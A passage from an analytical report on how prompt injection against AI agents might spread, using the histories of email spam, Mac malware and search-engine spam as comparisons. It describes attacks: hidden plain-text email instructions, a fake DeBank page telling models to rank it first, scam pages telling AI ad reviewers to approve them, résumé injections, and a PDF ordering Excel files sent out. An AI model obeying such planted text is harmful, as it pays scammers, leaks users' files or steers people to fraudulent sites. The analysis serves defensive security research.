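Zscaler also left out spending limits on purpose, in order to measure the most that an attacker could achieve. Many real agents can't pay for anything or have to ask first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four models account for 30% of the page's agent visits, that 5% of those agents can pay without asking, and that they do so half the time. The success rate is then:

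*0.30 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.75%*

The attacker would need about 6,700 encounters a month instead of 325.

The result can also change with what else the agent reads. Zscaler tested the same number of models on a second site, a copy of the cryptocurrency service DeBank, and asked them which addresses were trustworthy. None of the models accepted the fake when they also had the official DeBank site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it had other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had only the fake page.

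Zscaler reports that two of 26 models failed, but that total combines different conditions, and at most one model failed in any single condition. The attack never worked when the agent also found the real site, as an agent searching for DeBank usually will.

### O'Donnell's forecast for Mac malware

To be worthwhile, planting instructions must earn at least as much as the same effort would elsewhere, not just cover its costs. A criminal who already makes a living from phishing, for example, will compare planting instructions with sending more phishing emails. Security researchers tried in 2008 to predict when attackers would move from one kind of target to another, and their attempt is useful because we know how it turned out.

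When almost all malware attacked Windows, O'Donnell (2008), then at the security company Cloudmark, used game theory to predict when Apple's Macs would become worth attacking. According to a Forbes article (Greenberg, 2012), O'Donnell assumed that every computer is worth the same to an attacker, that all Windows users run antivirus software that catches a share *d* of new malware, and that no Mac users run any.

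Let *m* be the Mac share of all computers and *v* the value of infecting one. An attacker who targets Windows can expect to earn in proportion to (1 − *d*)(1 − *m*)*v*, because antivirus software stops a share *d* of the infections. An attacker who targets Macs can expect *mv*. The two are equally attractive when:

*(1 − d)(1 − m) = m*

*m = (1 − d) / (2 − d)*

O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software caught 80% of new malware. The threshold is then 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%, so attackers should have switched when one computer in six was a Mac.

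They didn't wait that long. In April 2012, a program called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs. Macs then made up only about 11% of computers, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). O'Donnell told Greenberg that antivirus software had become more effective than he had assumed. A test that March had found detection rates between 93.1% and 99.7%, depending on the product.

The formula is very sensitive to the detection rate. A rate of 87.6% would have given a threshold of 11%, so an error of less than eight percentage points was enough to explain the miss. But the measured rates are higher. Greenberg put 93% into the formula and got a threshold of 6.5%, which Apple had passed years earlier. At 99.7%, the threshold is 0.3%. Correcting the rate therefore makes the forecast much too early, whereas the original was too late.

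One reason may be the cost of switching, which O'Donnell acknowledged he had left out. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reports a researcher's explanation that criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware, but there was no real market in Mac tools, so anyone who wanted to attack Macs had to build their own. If switching costs a fraction *k* of the value of infecting every computer, the threshold becomes:

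*m = (1 − d + k) / (2 − d)*

With *d* at 93% and *k* at 5%, this comes to 11.2%, almost exactly the Mac share when Flashback appeared. The match is weak evidence for the formula, because the 5% is invented and a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any date in hindsight.

Luck and negligence also played a part. Flashback infected Macs through a Java flaw that Apple left unpatched for 48 days after Oracle, which makes Java, released a fix. If Apple had patched it sooner, the outbreak might have come later, even with the same market share.

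It isn't obvious when the forecast should count as having come true. In January 2008, Naraine's *Mac Malware Arrives with Market Share Gains* reported that fake security programs for Macs confirmed fears of a tipping point. In 2011, Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* suggested that O'Donnell's prediction was coming true because criminals were selling the first kit for building Mac malware, and pointed to the Mac share in Switzerland, Luxembourg and the United States. Engadget (2011) cited Mac shares of 11.7% to 17.6% for several countries, based on visits to popular websites. A reader could call the forecast correct by counting the kit and using the highest national shares, but would call it wrong after counting Flashback and using the overall share.

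Apple malware also seems to have grown gradually rather than suddenly, as the threshold suggests it would. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, counted practically no instances in 2003 and about 250 by April 2012, with a steady rise in between. Writing in SecurityBrief UK, a writer from the security company ESET had called the one-sixth figure arbitrary but agreed that more users would make Macs more profitable to attack. O'Donnell seems to have identified the forces at work, but his formula wasn't precise enough to predict when they would matter.

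A threshold for agents would have the same weakness. Let *a* be the share of a scam's readers that are agents, and suppose that an encounter with a person earns the attacker *R* times as much as an encounter with an agent. An attacker who has to choose should target agents when:

*a > R / (1 + R)*

If people are ten times as lucrative as agents, agents have to make up 91% of readers before switching to them is worthwhile, compared with 9% if agents are ten times as lucrative as people. This ratio, *R*, depends on success rates and permissions, which companies can change within months, so a forecaster who uses the formula to predict a date is mostly guessing at *R*.

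Competition could lower the threshold further. If ten equally skilled attackers share the income from people, the first to target agents gets all the income from agents. With *R* at 1, that attacker gains by switching once agents are 9% of readers, compared with 50% under the simple formula. A few attackers can therefore gain by switching early while most criminals are still better off targeting people.

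### Why planting might stay rare

Many attacks that work never become common. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley observe that most internet users take poor precautions yet come to no harm in a typical year. They argue that this is because an attacker who targets everyone at once has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

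Florêncio and Herley argue that mass attackers face a sum-of-effort defence, in which their return depends on how well everyone is protected. Security advice often assumes a weakest-link defence, in which one flaw is enough for the attacker to win, and this is sensible for a single target facing a determined opponent. Under a sum-of-effort defence, a company that lets its agent spend without limit might escape harm for years because most other agents have nothing to steal, so attackers never invest in reaching any agents.

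Herley's later paper shows how hard it can be to pick out the few worthwhile targets. Suppose that one company in 10,000 has an agent worth attacking, and that an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find a visible feature that is about 500 times (1/20 divided by 1/10,000) more common among the worthwhile companies than among the rest. The attacker can learn what that feature is only by studying victims, who are hard to find.

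This protects companies mainly against tailored attacks, such as an email written for one firm's invoice-processing agent. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page doesn't need to choose victims. Even if only one visiting agent in 10,000 can pay, the page can make money with enough traffic, because the other 9,999 visits cost the attacker almost nothing. Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that tailored attacks need victims whose wealth is both concentrated and visible. A company can therefore give up its protection by accident if it advertises what its agent can buy.

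A different argument for low rates is that criminals don't like learning new methods. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, consider attackers who already have a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Building another one has a large upfront cost, while continuing to use the old one costs very little. The old one earns less as people update their software, and the attacker has to decide when a replacement is worth the effort. In their model, the attacker waits as long as:

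*C / (rN) > δ / (λ + δ) × extra share of systems reached*

*C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* is the income per infected system and *N* is the number of systems. *λ* is the rate at which people fix their systems, and *δ* measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. Suppose there are a million systems worth $1 each, *λ* is 1 per year, *δ* is 0.1 per year, and the new exploit would reach another 10% of systems. The right-hand side is then about 0.009. The left-hand side is 0.02 for an exploit that costs $20,000, so an attacker would put it off. For one that costs $5,000, the left-hand side is 0.005, so the attacker would not wait.

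Allodi and colleagues compared the model's predictions with records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. For each computer, they checked whether pairs of attacks used the same flaw. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of the pairs still involved the same exploits. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, found that an exploit typically lasted two years before attackers replaced it.

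This supports Proofpoint's guess that criminals are in no hurry to target AI systems because targeting people still works. Rapid7, another security company, describes similar behavior among buyers of FraudGPT, an AI tool sold to criminals since 2023. Most use it to speed up old methods by writing phishing messages and scam scripts.

But the Symantec records can't show why attackers were slow. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that few people may have had the skills to write exploits, or that attackers may have struggled to find suppliers. Language models weaken both explanations, since they can write code and planted text for people who couldn't write it themselves. The data are also more than a decade old and come from one company's customers.

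The model gives another reason for caution about how long the delay will last. An exploit stops earning money when people fix the flaw, but no software update stops people from falling for scams, so phishing could stay profitable for a very long time. But if people hand their inboxes over to assistants, fewer of them will read phishing emails themselves, which would reduce a phisher's income much as a software update reduces the income from an old exploit. The spread of agents would then increase the reward for planting instructions while making phishing less profitable.

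### When the hidden text is almost free

All the arguments for low rates depend on planting being a separate activity with its own costs. Someone who already runs a scam may only need to add one more line of text. The builder of the fake documentation page and the phishers in Barracuda's example each targeted people and AI systems at once, so neither had to choose between them.

Instructions are particularly easy to hide in email because a message can contain both formatted and plain-text versions of its text. Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that in recent attacks the two versions are completely different. The recipient's email program displays the formatted version, while the unseen plain text contains an instruction that an AI system might pick up.

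Adding such text can cost very little. If it takes a scammer one minute, worth 33 cents, and 0.1% of encounters with agents yield a $3 payment, the scammer recovers that cost after 110 encounters. Covering the $150 subscription takes 50,000 encounters. The extra line is therefore worth trying even before many people use agents.

Attackers who avoid work will still take a second source of income if it requires almost no extra effort. Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers generally used only one exploit per version of a program, with a single exception in Internet Explorer 7. There, the code for one exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the code for the other, so adding the second took almost no work.

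However, if hidden text were free and earned anything at all, almost every scam page should already contain it, yet judging by the scans, malicious instructions seem to be very rare. Perhaps the expected income is also close to zero because so few agents can pay, or perhaps most scammers haven't thought of it. Either way, the low cost alone isn't enough to predict when the practice will spread.

Planting instructions may also reduce what the original scam earns. Suppose that a campaign earns $1,000 a month from people, and that filters learn to treat invisible text as suspicious and block 2% more of its messages. The scammer loses $20 a month. If 0.1% of encounters with agents succeed and each success earns $3, it takes about 6,700 encounters a month to recover that loss. A scammer with a larger existing income has more to lose. The loss may be small for now. Proofpoint examined a PDF from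 one of the criminal tools that contained an instruction to send all Excel files to an outside address, and none of the scanners on the file-checking service VirusTotal flagged it.

In some cases the hidden text helps the original scam. Proofpoint cites a scam page, found by Unit 42, that contained instructions telling AI ad reviewers to approve it. If the trick works, the page reaches more people, and the scammer earns money from them in the usual way. The scam doesn't need an agent that can make payments, so the incentive doesn't depend on how widely such agents are adopted, and limiting their spending wouldn't remove it.

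Even if every scammer added hidden text, there would be a limit to how much this could raise prevalence. If one in 1,000 emails that an assistant reads is phishing, at most one in 1,000 would carry an instruction added this way. That would still be serious, since an assistant that reads 100 emails a day would encounter one about every ten days. To exceed that rate, attackers would have to create messages or pages they otherwise wouldn't have, and the ordinary break-even condition would apply again.

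The change could also come quickly. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom build their own technology and usually take it from a shared pool, much of it for sale. Customers of Tycoon, a service that rented out phishing tools, often sent calendar invitations with links to password-stealing pages before a crackdown on the service. Proofpoint found that newer tools put instructions for AI assistants into such invitations, which can appear in a person's calendar without being accepted. If the developer of a popular phishing service made hidden text a default setting, thousands of messages might carry it the next day, without any customer having worked out whether it was profitable.

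The reply therefore refutes a strong version of the case for low rates, which holds that planting will stay rare until agents exceed some share of all readers. It gives much less reason to expect harm to rise, since planting could become more common well before successful thefts do.

### People who plant for other reasons

Site owners, not thieves, placed most of the planted instructions that researchers have counted, often to stop AI companies from collecting their content. An instruction may seem worthwhile to them even if very few systems obey it. As more agents browse the web, sites get more automated visits that bring no customers or advertising income, so owners could plant more of these instructions even if no agent could spend money.

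Promoters earn their money indirectly. A hotel that wants a chatbot to recommend it needs the chatbot only to read and answer, not to have access to anyone's card. The fake DeBank site used the same method for a worse purpose. Its hidden text told models to rank the site first for searches such as "DeBank Login" and "Is DeBank safe?", and to avoid mentioning the word "Auction", which was part of its real address. If a chatbot passed on that advice, a person might visit the site and type in details that give access to their savings, and limits on what agents can spend wouldn't prevent this.

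A job applicant can add an invisible instruction to a résumé in seconds, and a single success could be worth a year's salary. The main risk is that an employer notices and rejects them for it. Applicants don't know which employers use AI to screen résumés, so the practice is likely to spread as more applicants come to believe it works, whether or not it does.

Pranksters may plant instructions to get a funny screenshot. They need only one agent to follow the instructions, and may not care if none does. The number of pranksters probably depends more on news coverage than on agents' spending limits, and could fall as the joke gets old.

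Some planted instructions, such as commands to delete every file on a machine, are meant to do damage without earning anything. Herley analyzes only attackers who want money and leaves open which targets are most at risk from the others. Someone who wants an agent to wipe a disk for fun doesn't need to recover a subscription fee, so even proof that planting loses money would not rule out such attacks.

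## Email spam: how it grew and what limited it

Spam existed for decades before it became a serious problem. In May 1978, Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, emailed an advertisement to about 400 people on ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Many of them complained, and few people copied him. In April 1994, the lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel used a program to advertise their green card services in thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, an early network of public message boards. Although Usenet wasn't email, their campaign showed how cheaply one person could reach a huge audience. Less than ten years later, most email was spam.

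### Spam's share of email

The most useful early figures come from Brightmail, which sold anti-spam software. According to ClickZ's *Brightmail Steps Up Fight Against Spam With Version 5.0 Release*, Brightmail processed about 10% of all internet email, and its figures give the share of those messages that its software judged to be spam. The Congressional Research Service (2006) gives Brightmail's numbers for January 2001 and July 2004. ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo* (2003) adds a figure for April 2001, and ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo* (2004) has a monthly series from February 2003.

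Two figures for the period in between come from the US Senate Commerce Committee's *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (2003). The committee didn't say who produced them, but they fit Brightmail's series, and Brightmail had testified to the committee. Symantec (2004), which bought Brightmail that year, continued the series.

Other companies measured spam differently. MessageLabs, a rival of Brightmail, measured unsolicited bulk email as a share of US email (Gaudin, 2004, *Record Broken*). Kaspersky (2026) covers email worldwide and counts scams, phishing and malware as spam.

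| Date | Spam's share | Series | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | 8% | Brightmail | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2001 | 7% | Brightmail | ClickZ |
| September 2001 | 8% | Probably Brightmail | Senate Commerce Committee |
| April 2002 | 18% | Probably Brightmail | Senate Commerce Committee |
| April 2003 | 46% | Brightmail | ClickZ |
| January 2004 | 60% | Brightmail | ClickZ |
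| April 2004 | 64% | Brightmail, continued by Symantec | Symantec |
| July 2004 | 65% | Brightmail, continued by Symantec | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2004 | 82% | MessageLabs, US email only | Gaudin |
| 2025 | 45% | Kaspersky, email worldwide | Kaspersky |

As with the ClawHub counts, the methods differ too much to join these series. In April 2004, Brightmail's method gave 64% and MessageLabs' gave 82%, so switching from Brightmail to MessageLabs would add 18 percentage points even if spam hadn't grown. At a U.S. Senate hearing that year, Senator John McCain gave the range as 64% to 83%.

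How accurate a forecast looks can depend on whose data is used to check it. In early 2004, ClickZ calculated that spam could reach nearly 80% of email by the end of the year if it kept rising by two percentage points a month. Brightmail's figure rose only five points in the next six months, which makes the forecast look too high, but MessageLabs' figure had already passed 80% in April.

Around 2009 and 2010, security companies commonly estimated that close to 90% of email was spam, so Kaspersky's 45% suggests a large fall since then. The size of the fall is uncertain because each company sees only its own customers' email.

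Most spam was also advertising rather than theft. In January 2004, scams and fraud made up 12% of the spam that Brightmail sorted into categories, or about 7% of all email. But the Federal Trade Commission found false or misleading information in 66% of the spam it examined. As with planted instructions, the malicious share depends heavily on how one defines "malicious".

### How fast it grew

A share can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow down eventually, even if spammers keep doubling the number of messages they send. The ratio of spam to other email has no such ceiling. If *s* is spam's share, the ratio is:

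*r = s / (1 − s)*

When spam is 46% of email, there are 85 spam messages for every 100 other messages. If spammers send twice as many messages while other email stays the same, the ratio doubles to 170 per 100, but spam's share of email rises only to 63%.

| Period | Share | Spam per 100 other messages | Doubling time of share | Doubling time of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to April 2002 | 8% to 18% | 9 to 22 | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |
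| April 2002 to April 2003 | 18% to 46% | 22 to 85 | 8.9 months | 6.1 months |
| April 2003 to April 2004 | 46% to 64% | 85 to 178 | 25 months | 11 months |

During the steep period, from September 2001 to April 2003, the ratio grew about fourfold a year. The share's growth later slowed partly because a share can't exceed 100%, but the ratio's growth slowed too. EarthLink, then the third-largest US internet provider, reported that incoming spam rose 500% over 18 months. That is a doubling time of seven months, which fits Brightmail's figures fairly well.

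The figures from January to September 2001 may be more useful to a forecaster than the steep ones that followed. Spam showed no visible trend, at 8% of email in January, 7% in April and 8% in September. Nineteen months later, the ratio of spam to other email was nearly ten times as high, so a flat year was clearly a poor guide to the next two. The early figures are few and rounded, and the one for January may be an average for the year. Microsoft's *A visual history of spam (and virus) email* charts an employee's largely unfiltered mailbox, where spam showed some growth in 2001 and grew much faster in 2002.

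Counts of blocked messages can exaggerate growth. America Online blocked 500 million spam messages a day in December 2002 and up to 2.4 billion in May 2003, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. That is a doubling time of just over two months, but the share of email that Brightmail classed as spam rose only from 42% to 48% between February and May. America Online had probably improved its filters or become a more popular target, so its counts are weak evidence of how fast spam grew across all email. A security company's count of blocked planted instructions would have the same problem.

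How long spam lagged behind email depends on the starting date. Pew Research Center found that just under 30 million US workers had internet access at work in March 2000, and over 57 million did in October 2002, almost all of whom had email accounts. Brightmail's measure of spam's share of email reached 50% in July 2003, more than three years after Pew's first figure. The true lag was probably longer, because email was already common in offices by March 2000. It is nine years if counted from Canter and Siegel's advertisement and 25 if counted from Thuerk's.

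Growth in the number of users can't explain the surge by itself. At the pace Pew measured, the number of workers online would double about every 33 months, while the ratio of spam to other email was doubling every six months. Automation probably explains some of the difference. The Senate committee describes programs that collected addresses from websites, and others that guessed millions of addresses and recorded which ones a mail server accepted. Spammers also hid where their messages came from by sending them through badly configured servers abroad.

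### What 28 sales can pay for

Spammers rarely publish their accounts, so Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured sales from spam by infiltrating a botnet, a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely (*Spamalytics*, 2008). In this botnet, called Storm, some infected PCs sent the spam and others relayed orders to them from a few central servers. The researchers ran eight of the relays and changed the links in the messages passing through.

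Anyone who clicked on a changed link in a pharmacy advertisement landed on the researchers' copy of the pharmacy's website. The copy had a working shopping cart but returned an error at checkout, and the researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. They excluded visits by security companies' software. Storm would have sent the messages anyway, so the experiment created no extra spam.

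Over 26 days, they followed almost 348 million pharmacy messages:

| Stage | Number | Compared with the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | |
| Messages accepted by a mail server | About 82.7 million | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, or about $98 each. All but one were for "male-enhancement" products. Each sale took an average of 12.4 million messages.

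A spam campaign breaks even when the average profit per message equals the cost of sending one, leaving aside fixed costs such as web hosting.

Pharmacies typically paid spammers a commission of 40% to 50%. At 50%, a spammer would make about $49 per sale. Kanich and colleagues cite a cost of at least 25 cents a letter for advertising by post, so a postal advertiser making the same amount per sale would need at least one sale per 195 letters to cover that cost. The going rate for sending spam was a little under $80 per million messages, which a spammer could cover with one sale per 610,000 messages, a response rate about 3,000 times lower than the postal advertiser would need.

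But Storm's response rate was lower still. Sending the 348 million messages at the going rate would have cost the spammer more than $25,000, and the campaign would have earned about $1,400. To break even, the spammer would have had to pay no more than about $4 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators sent the pharmacy spam themselves and so paid no one for delivery. Their main cost would then have been the work of two or three good programmers.

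The researchers estimated that their relays handled 1.5% of Storm's activity. If the sample was typical, the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year before the pharmacy took its share. Because this estimate rests on only 28 sales, its 95% range from chance alone is roughly $2.3 million to $5.1 million. The researchers warn strongly against applying their response rates to other campaigns, so the rate of 1 in 12.4 million can't be used as an estimate for AI agents.

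In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) drew on research of this kind to estimate the income of the whole trade. They put the gross revenue of spammers and their merchants at about $200 million a year worldwide, and the cost to American companies and consumers at almost $20 billion. By these estimates, spam does about a hundred times as much damage as it earns, so planted instructions could do a lot of harm even if they never earned criminals much.

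The two studies agree reasonably well. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day. Dividing $200 million a year by that volume gives about $4.60 per million messages, compared with $7.90 for the Storm campaign. The estimates come from different years and methods, but both suggest that spam could continue at a very large volume while earning very little per message.

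### Messages sent and messages seen

Filters affected what people saw much more than what spammers sent. Kanich and colleagues added their own test addresses to Storm's mailing lists and checked which pharmacy messages reached the inbox. Of every million messages sent to each service, about 68 reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about 1,300 per million.

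If 65% of the email addressed to someone is spam, and their filter performs as well as Gmail's did in this test, they would see about one spam message for every 7,900 legitimate ones. Real inboxes probably had more spam than this, since the test covered a single botnet's campaign over a few weeks. But the gap between spam sent and spam seen is large enough that spam's share of email is a poor guide to how often people read it.

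Some of this protection came from blacklists, which let a mail server refuse messages from computers known to send spam. The researchers checked one such list for Storm's infected PCs and found that 81% of those that reported on their deliveries appeared on it at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half.

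Spammers could partly make up for better filters by sending more. If a filter improves from blocking 90% of messages to blocking 99%, the spammer has to send ten times as many to reach the same number of inboxes. In early 2004, iTnews' *Spam hits new heights in February* quoted a prediction that sending more would eventually become uneconomic and that spam would be under control within a couple of years.

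The prediction was wrong about the number of messages sent. The Senate Commerce Committee cites an estimate of 7.3 billion spam messages a day in 2003, and Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of 120 billion five years later. If the two estimates are comparable, the volume doubled about every 15 months. For many email users, though, the problem shrank. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Spam* (2008), Pew surveys found that the share of internet users who called spam a big problem fell from 25% in 2003 to 18% in 2007. By then, 71% of users had filters.

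Kanich and colleagues found that many small email domains had no effective defence against spam. Together, these domains made up a significant share of Storm's targets. Response rates were lowest in the United States and highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria. The researchers attribute most of these differences to filtering and user education rather than to interest in the products. Spam could stay profitable even when the biggest providers blocked nearly all of it, because some inboxes were still easy to reach.

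### Takedowns and payments

Legislation had no obvious effect on the volume of spam. The CAN-SPAM Act, a US law that banned deceptive commercial email, took effect in January 2004, and Brightmail's figure rose from 60% that month to 65% in July. It might have risen faster without the law, but enforcement was difficult. Brightmail had told the Senate committee that nearly 90% of spam was untraceable.

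Botnets were a better target because thousands of infected PCs depended on a few central servers. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several large spam botnets. Worldwide spam volume fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight. But the PCs were still infected, so the operators could set up new servers and reconnect them. Spam was back near its earlier volume by the following spring.

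If spam volume falls by two-thirds and then recovers steadily over four months, the total reduction equals about six weeks of spam at the normal rate. That is a real benefit, but a safety case that assumed the lower rate would last a year would have been badly wrong.

In March 2011, Microsoft and US marshals seized the servers controlling Rustock, then one of the largest spam botnets. Spam volume fell by about a third within days and didn't recover as it had after McColo. Other pressures on the spam trade were growing in the same period, so Rustock's removal wasn't the only cause of the lasting drop.

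One of those pressures was on payments. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission told the Senate committee in 2003 that the agency's spam investigations worked better when they followed the money. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the spam business from end to end and bought products from advertised sites to see who handled the payments. One bank in Azerbaijan processed over 60% of the purchases, according to the project page at ICIR, a research centre in Berkeley.

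A spammer can replace an infected PC in minutes, but few banks want to process payments for illegal pharmacies. Suppose a spammer earns $4 per million messages, spends $2 on sending them, and relies on one bank for 60% of the income. If the bank closes the accounts and the merchants can't replace it, income falls to $1.60 and the campaign loses money, even though every infected PC still works. The test purchases show where such pressure would reduce spammers' income, but not how much spam it prevented. The effect would also depend on how long merchants took to find another bank.

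### From inboxes to agents

A spammer can reach twice as many people by sending a message to twice as many addresses, but the author of a planted web page has to wait for agents to visit. At 5,000 visits a month, a page with Storm's response rate would make one sale every 200 years. Unless web attackers can attract far more visits, they can't make up for a falling success rate with volume, as spammers did. This is a good reason to doubt that planted instructions will ever fill most of the web as spam filled email.

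It doesn't apply to instructions planted in emails, which attackers can send in bulk like any other spam. How often an AI assistant encounters these instructions depends on which emails it reads. An assistant that reads only the inbox benefits from the spam filter, while one that also searches the junk folder or reads messages before filtering would encounter far more.

Agents could also be much more likely than people to buy. On the Storm researchers' pharmacy site, automated visitors made 87% of the page requests, not counting images, but never tried to buy anything. Most of these visitors probably belonged to security companies. An agent with a payment card can buy things, and copies of the same model may all fall for the same text, whereas spammers had to reach millions of people to find one unusually willing buyer.

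Spam is a useful comparison for how fast planted instructions might grow, but not for how common they are. Khodayari and colleagues' data show at most about 0.13 malicious planted instructions per million web pages. If that rate doubled every six months, as the ratio of spam to other email did in its steepest years, it would take about eight years to reach 1% of pages. This calculation is limited because nobody measured how quickly spam rose from almost nothing to 8%, and because agents may encounter malicious pages much more often than their share of the web suggests.

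Spam filtering methods should work only partly against instructions planted for AI agents. Blacklists worked quickly because spammers sent huge numbers of messages, including to decoy addresses that nobody used for real email. A planted page might reach only a few agents belonging to different companies, and no single company would see enough to recognise a campaign. Companies could detect more campaigns by sharing reports and sending decoy agents to suspicious sites. Attackers who reuse the same wording on many pages would be easier to catch.

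Pressure on payments should work against scams like the $3 licence when the agent pays by card. It would do little against an attacker who takes cryptocurrency, and nothing against one who only wants the agent to delete files.

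## Search-engine spam: how it grew and what limited it

Search-engine spam is the closest precedent for instructions planted on web pages. Spammers also wrote text for a machine and often hid it from people. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004), in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, define web spam as pages that exist only to mislead search engines into sending people to certain sites. But a fooled search engine only ranks a page too high, and a person still has to visit and buy something, whereas a fooled agent may pay or send files by itself.

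### How rankings became worth cheating for

By the early 2000s, many people found shops through search engines. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) cites a study in which about 80% of users looked at no more than the first three pages of results. Americans spent $69.2 billion online in 2004, so a shop could gain a lot by moving up the results, even if its products and prices stayed the same.

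Each visitor was worth very little. Castillo and Davison (2011), in *Adversarial Web Search*, cite an estimate of what spammers expected to earn in 2005: a few dollars for a sale on Amazon or eBay, about $6 for a sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 for a new member of a pornographic site. If one visitor in 10,000 bought Viagra, a million page views would bring in $600. Spammers therefore needed huge numbers of visits, and they used several methods to get them:

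- Keyword stuffing fills a page with popular search terms that have little to do with the rest of it.
- White-on-white text puts such words where software will read them and people won't. Google's current spam policy also bans text positioned off the screen, which is how the builder of the fake Python documentation hid instructions from people.
- A link farm is a group of pages that someone creates to link to a target page, so that the target looks popular.
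- Cloaking, which could also hide planted instructions from scans, originally targeted search engines. Google's example is a site that shows the crawler travel destinations and shows people discount drugs.

Google (2017) reported that spam aimed at phone users increased significantly in 2016, as more people searched on their phones. This is modest evidence that planted instructions will increase as people hand more of their browsing to agents.

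### How much of the web was spam

The best early estimates come from researchers who sampled pages and judged each one by hand. *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011) summarises two samples that Fetterly and colleagues took at Microsoft. Ntoulas and colleagues later drew a much larger sample from 105 million pages collected by MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine.

| Pages collected | Pages judged | Spam | Share | 95% range |
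|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2002 | 535 | 37 | 6.9% | 4.8% to 9.1% |
| November 2002 to February 2003 | 751 | 61 | 8.1% | 6.2% to 10.1% |
| August 2004, English only | 17,168 | 2,364 | 13.8% | 13.3% to 14.3% |

The first two ranges overlap too much to provide real evidence of growth. From the second sample to the third, spam rose from about 9 to 16 pages per 100 other pages, a doubling time of 23 months. Email spam also started from a share of 8%, in September 2001, but it reached 46% in 19 months.

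The web figures may understate the growth. The MSN crawler favoured important pages and already discarded some spam, so Ntoulas and colleagues call their estimate conservative. The third sample also covered only English pages. In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2004) wrote that web spam had recently "increased dramatically" and was degrading search results, but this was a general impression and they gave no rate.

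As with planted instructions, the share of pages that were spam varied widely between parts of the web. About 70% of the sampled pages on .biz domains were spam, compared with none of those on .edu domains.

People also disagreed about what counted as spam. Castillo and Davison report that agreement between human judges was poor in one study and moderate in another. Spam can therefore appear to have grown when a later study defines it more loosely.

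A few spammers could produce an enormous number of pages. In *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005) report a large number of spam pages that came from a handful of servers in Germany. Software assembled the pages from a large collection of grammatical German sentences. As with planted instructions, counting pages would have given a very different impression of the amount of spam activity than counting servers.

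### Why Google's daily counts are not prevalence

For later years, the main source is Google's series of reports on search spam. Google reported discovering more than 25 billion spam pages a day in 2019 (Google, 2020) and 40 billion a day in 2020 (Google, 2021). The next two reports (Google, 2022; Google, 2023) compared the number of spam sites detected with the previous year's number and gave no daily page count.

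| Year | Spam that Google found | Spam among the results people visited |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 25 billion pages a day | Under 1% |
| 2020 | 40 billion pages a day | Under 1% |
| 2021 | Nearly 6 times as many sites as in 2020 | Under 1% |
| 2022 | 5 times as many sites as in 2021 | Under 1% |

Twenty-five billion spam pages a day is more than 9 trillion a year. Google's index, the collection of pages it can show in results, held "hundreds of billions" of pages at the time. Most of the spam must therefore have stayed out of the index or left it quickly, unless Google counted the same pages many times. Dividing the daily count by the size of the index would give a meaningless number.

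The count also depends on how Google crawls the web. Castillo and Davison describe sites whose software generates an endless supply of new pages for crawlers. A crawler that stops after 1,000 pages on such a site finds 1,000 spam pages, and one that continues to 10,000 finds ten times as many, even though the number of spammers and the risk to people using the search engine are the same.

Multiplying the increases in spam sites for 2021 and 2022 gives nearly a thirtyfold rise in two years. But Google credits these increases largely to improvements in SpamBrain, its detection software, so they have the same weakness as America Online's counts of blocked email.

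### How spammers responded to changes in ranking

Early search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, which the page's author controls. Castillo and Davison write that one motive for PageRank, Google's original method of scoring pages by their links, was to use information that the author doesn't control. In a common version of the formula:

*score of a page = (1 − d)/N + d × sum of (score of each linking page ÷ number of links on that page)*

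*N* is the total number of pages, and *d* is usually 0.85. The average score is about 1/*N*, but even a page with no incoming links gets 0.15/*N*. A spammer can exploit this by creating 1,000 worthless pages that each link only to the same target. Each page passes on 0.85 × 0.15/*N*, so the target gets about 128/*N*, or 128 times the average, even if no other page links to it.

Castillo and Davison cite a study by Eiron and colleagues that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank. Link manipulation explained the positions of 11 of the top 20. No comparable measurement exists from before link farms appeared, so the study shows that spammers had beaten the basic PageRank formula, but not how quickly.

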